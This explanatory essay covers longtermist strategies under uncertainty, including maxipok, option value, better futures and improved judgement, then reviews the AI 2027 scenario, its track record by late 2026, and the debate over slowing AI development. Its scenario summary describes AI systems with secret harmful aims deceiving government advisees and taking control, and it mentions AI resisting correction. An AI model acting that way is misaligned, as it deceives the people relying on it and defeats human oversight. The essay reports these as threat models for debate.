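In 2020, David Thorstad and Mogensen suggested that people who can't tell which acts will turn out best could use heuristics, simple rules for choosing without calculating every consequence. A donor might support the charity with the best measured results and ignore its effects on later centuries. This makes the decision manageable, and ignoring poor information sometimes leads to a better choice.

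DiGiovanni objects that a heuristic gives an impartial reason to prefer an act only if there is reason to think it picks acts with better total consequences. People can't test a rule for improving the next million years the way they can test a rule for choosing doctors, by seeing which patients recover. A donor could still adopt the heuristic because it is practical or because the children need help now. That would be a sensible response to cluelessness, but it wouldn't show that the donor knows which acts have better total consequences.

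### How coarse is too coarse

Much of the dispute now concerns when people's understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. Michael Dickens argues that next year's politics, like the far future, will be unprecedented in many ways, yet most people trust a forecaster with a good record to predict it. If that is reasonable, he argues, a weaker kind of guess about the far future should be reasonable too. DiGiovanni thinks a best guess is no longer supported once comparing acts depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

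Jim Buhler (2026) replies in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that it is unclear where that point lies, and that impartial concern can still justify a choice in at least some contrived situations. One such case would refute the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it would not help most donors, who need to know whether impartial concern justifies their own choice.

DiGiovanni suggests gathering evidence on this by testing forecasting methods in fields where new discoveries have often overturned earlier conclusions. If a method stayed accurate as such discoveries became more common, donors would have more reason to trust its forecasts of the far future. If its accuracy fell sharply, its success in predicting elections would be little evidence that it could predict the next thousand years.

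## Ways of steering towards a good future

People who think they can influence the far future, despite worries about cluelessness, disagree about what to try. Some would prevent disasters first, and some would put off every irreversible choice. Others would work towards a better kind of society, or help later generations choose well.

### Preventing catastrophe before all else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his rule, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids such a catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern. He argues that the future could hold so many lives that even slightly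 reducing the risk of losing them outweighs almost any other benefit.

Maxipok requires less knowledge than maximising expected utility, because nobody has to rank the acceptable outcomes. People with different ideals can follow it, but they still have to know which acts lower the total risk and how bad a permanent loss must be to count as drastic.

The rule can fail because it treats all acceptable futures as equal. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* imagines a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable through lasting authoritarian control. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, then:

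without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

with it: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Someone who followed maxipok, and so cared only about existential risk, would support the government even though it lowers expected value. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) say that maxipok assumes futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They doubt this because early decisions about the values built into powerful AI, or about the first global institutions, could permanently make a surviving civilisation better or worse.

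Defenders of maxipok can count a very bad permanent regime as an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition allows it. But a 5 per cent loss is hardly drastic, which the definition requires. If defenders stretch the definition to cover losses that small, they lose the rule's main advantage, which is that it avoids comparing futures in which humanity survives.

### Keeping options open

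In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden disadvantage, because it prevents people from using what they learn later. Suppose the town could drain its salt marsh and build houses there. There is a 50% chance that the marsh is an important nursery for fish, and the town will find out in ten years whether it is. The table gives illustrative benefits.

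| | First ten years | Next ten years, if fish depend on the marsh | Next ten years, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Marsh | 7 | 18 | 0 |

The houses have the higher expected benefit in both periods, 10 against 7 and then 10 against 9, so building now seems best, with a total of 20. But the town can also keep the marsh for ten years and then decide:

7 + 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 21

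If the town waited but then had to build no matter what it learned, it would get only 17. The freedom to respond to the news is therefore worth 4, which is more than the 3 the town gives up by waiting. This benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something that could change their decision and the option is still available. Suppose there is a chance q that the rising sea drowns the marsh in the first ten years. Waiting is then worth 21 − 4q, so the town should build now if q is above 25 per cent.

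MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have applied similar reasoning to civilisation as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and then begin a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what a good future would be before they do anything irreversible. People could do this without knowing the final goal in advance, as long as they could recognise which steps are irreversible.

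The economist Robin Hanson, a prominent opponent, argued in 2021 that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes would require a powerful central authority, which might never allow change again. Delay also closes options because people who could have benefited from new medicines die, and risks accumulate. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one in 500 years is about 39 per cent.

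Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040* (2026) centres on a more limited delay. It recommends that governments put off superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The plan relies on cooperation between the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) defends it as a minimum standard against which voters can judge a politician's own vision.

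### Aiming at a better society

In 2025, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in a series of essays that survival may capture little of the value the future could have. Their starting point is a simple product:

expected value = chance of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent but expects a surviving civilisation to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. At 80 and 10 per cent, the expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the quality of the surviving future would raise it to 16 per cent. *Better Futures* adds that fewer people work on improving quality than on survival, though progress on quality is probably harder.

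The low figure for quality comes partly from a model that multiplies many factors together. If a future has ten important features and achieves 80 per cent of what is possible on each, it is worth only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the best. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that the factors in this model can't fall below zero, although a future could easily be worse than nothing. If the future could be that bad, making survival more likely could do harm, and avoiding terrible futures might matter more than reaching the best one. The result also depends heavily on the number of factors. With 100 factors at 80 per cent, the future would be worth about two ten-billionths of the best.

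People who follow this strategy need to know which of the futures where humanity survives are better, so they face all the difficulties of moral uncertainty. They also need to find actions they can take now whose effects will last. The essays argue that such actions exist this century, and MacAskill and Assadi developed the same idea in their January 2026 attack on maxipok.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper opposed designing whole societies. He thought that planners who change everything at once cannot foresee the results, and cannot learn from them because they cannot tell which change caused which effect. He also thought that people would disagree about the ideal society, and that planners who could not settle the disagreement by argument would be tempted to use force. He preferred piecemeal reform, in which people pick an evil they agree on, try a limited remedy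 and correct their mistakes.

His objection is strong against a detailed blueprint, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not offer one. MacAskill has proposed aiming for what he calls viatopia, a society that is well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be, without being ideal itself. Piecemeal reform also has a limit, since it works only if people survive their mistakes and can still correct them. This condition holds for a town's bus timetable, which can be adjusted every year, but it may not hold for an AI system that resists correction.

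### Helping later people choose well

If nobody knows enough to choose the future now, people can try to improve the judgement and institutions of those who will choose later. They might train forecasters, protect a free press, or give voters and officials better advice. This strategy requires the least knowledge of what a good future is, but people still need to know what good judgement looks like, and judgement is hard to test on questions about the far future.

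AI could help a great deal, because it now forecasts many short-term events about as well as the best human forecasters and can advise anyone. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full version of the plan for a delay, has a supplement on using AI to improve how people form beliefs. But sound advice also makes people with bad aims more effective, and good institutions take time to build. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that any plan that assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027 is bad.

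When many people rely on the same adviser, they risk all making the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 towns each face a similar decision and each has an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time. If the advisers make mistakes independently, about 200 towns will choose badly and the others can help them recover. If every town uses the same AI model, there may instead be a 20 per cent chance that all 1,000 choose badly. The average number of mistakes is the same, but if all the towns choose badly, none is left to notice the error or help the others.

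Consulting several advisers protects a town from bad advice only if the advisers make different errors. A majority of five independent advisers, each right 80 per cent of the time, is right about 94 per cent of the time, while five copies of one model that all make the same errors are still right only 80 per cent of the time. Models from different companies may also share errors, because developers train them on much of the same text.

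### How "AI 2027" was written

*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, describes AI speeding up AI research until it produces superintelligence at the end of 2027. China steals an advanced American model, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down after signs that the newest AI has its own goals. If the committee races on, governments come to rely on AI advisers with secretly harmful aims, and the AI takes control and kills almost everyone in 2030. If it slows down for a few months, researchers make the American AI safe.

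*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on feedback from more than 100 people. The more hopeful ending was added after the first was finished. The scenario's stated aim was to predict accurately, not to recommend a course of action, and the team hoped that others would publish competing scenarios.

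Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, describes a trade-off between detail and probability in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, so it included specifics that were individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. But choosing the most likely event at every step can also mislead. If an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a story built from the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, although the chance of at least one in two years is about 52 per cent.

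When the AI 2027 team tried to write out a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, they could not find one that seemed politically realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the work but considers even the published slowdown ending wildly optimistic.

### How its predictions stood by late 2026

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table gives four of the results.

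| Subject | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of coding ability by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some of the descriptive ones were easy, since they described things already true at publication.

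The authors' forecasts moved both later and earlier. Lifland says Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 for human-level AI when the story came out, and later moved it to about 2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their view again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers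 to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

The evidence for this is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue the opposite. On real work, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only at tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam calculates that the original scenario overstated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold, though he acknowledges that its authors expected benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones.

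Both findings could be true, since AI can speed up a laboratory by doing thousands of short tasks while people still direct the work. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would substantially speed up AI research by 2026, but it overestimated how long AI could work reliably on its own. Its most dramatic predictions are for 2027 and later, so nobody can check them yet.

### Whether one vivid story helped

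The story reached far more people than its authors expected. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on one in *The Guardian*, notes that US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to the story in an interview. Lifland thinks that people who entered AI safety because of the story often had a clearer idea of the danger than they otherwise would have.

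Because of the title, many readers fixed on the year 2027 and treated it as the whole claim. Lifland was also disappointed that few good alternative scenarios followed, even though the authors had offered prizes. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, argues that such stories work as marketing for AI companies, which raise money by persuading investors that human-level AI is close.

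Nobody has measured whether the scenario led to better plans. *The As-If Machine* (2026) provides related evidence from an experiment in which people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under possible future policies. The stories made distant risks feel closer. They changed attitudes substantially on satellite cybersecurity but only weakly on science funding, and people who knew less about an issue changed their attitudes more. A vivid story can therefore draw attention to a danger without giving people a sound view of what to do, and it may have the most influence on those least able to judge it.

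The scenario probably helped people notice a possible future more than it helped them compare plans. Several scenarios would be better for comparing plans. The Centre for Future Generations has published a set with different assumptions about progress and power. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) also wants many competing scenarios, including some that work through rival policies in detail, because an abstract plan can hide contradictions.

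### Whether to slow AI development now

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The table shows what each strategy would imply.

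| Strategy | Reason to slow down | Reason to oppose a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophe | More time to make AI safe | Reckless developers may take the lead |
| Keep options open | Superintelligence may be impossible to undo | Temporary controls may become permanent |
| Aim at a better society | Time to settle who will control AI and for whose benefit | The controls may concentrate power |
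| Improve judgement | Time for voters and officials to understand the evidence | Useful AI advice may arrive later |

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without a slowdown and 10 per cent if every major developer joins one, but 25 per cent if a reckless developer refuses and takes the lead. Someone following maxipok should support attempting a slowdown if the chance that everyone joins is above one third. Now suppose everyone would join, but only under an authority that made the surviving future less valuable. Someone following maxipok would still support the slowdown. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's approach, the slowdown would be a mistake if the future lost more than about 11 per cent of its value, because 0.9 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8.

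The strategies disagree most about how much power to give whoever enforces a slowdown, and less about how to design it. A slowdown that other countries can verify would reduce the advantage of cheating, and fixed renewal dates would make it harder for temporary controls to become permanent. Zvi adds that a plan should have a fallback in case superintelligence does not arrive in 2027.

All four strategies also depend on knowing how fast AI is advancing, so supporters of each have a reason to back outside inspection. But publishing everything could make the danger worse. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Companies could instead give several independent evaluators full access and let them publish their conclusions,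 so the public would not have to rely on one company or one evaluator.
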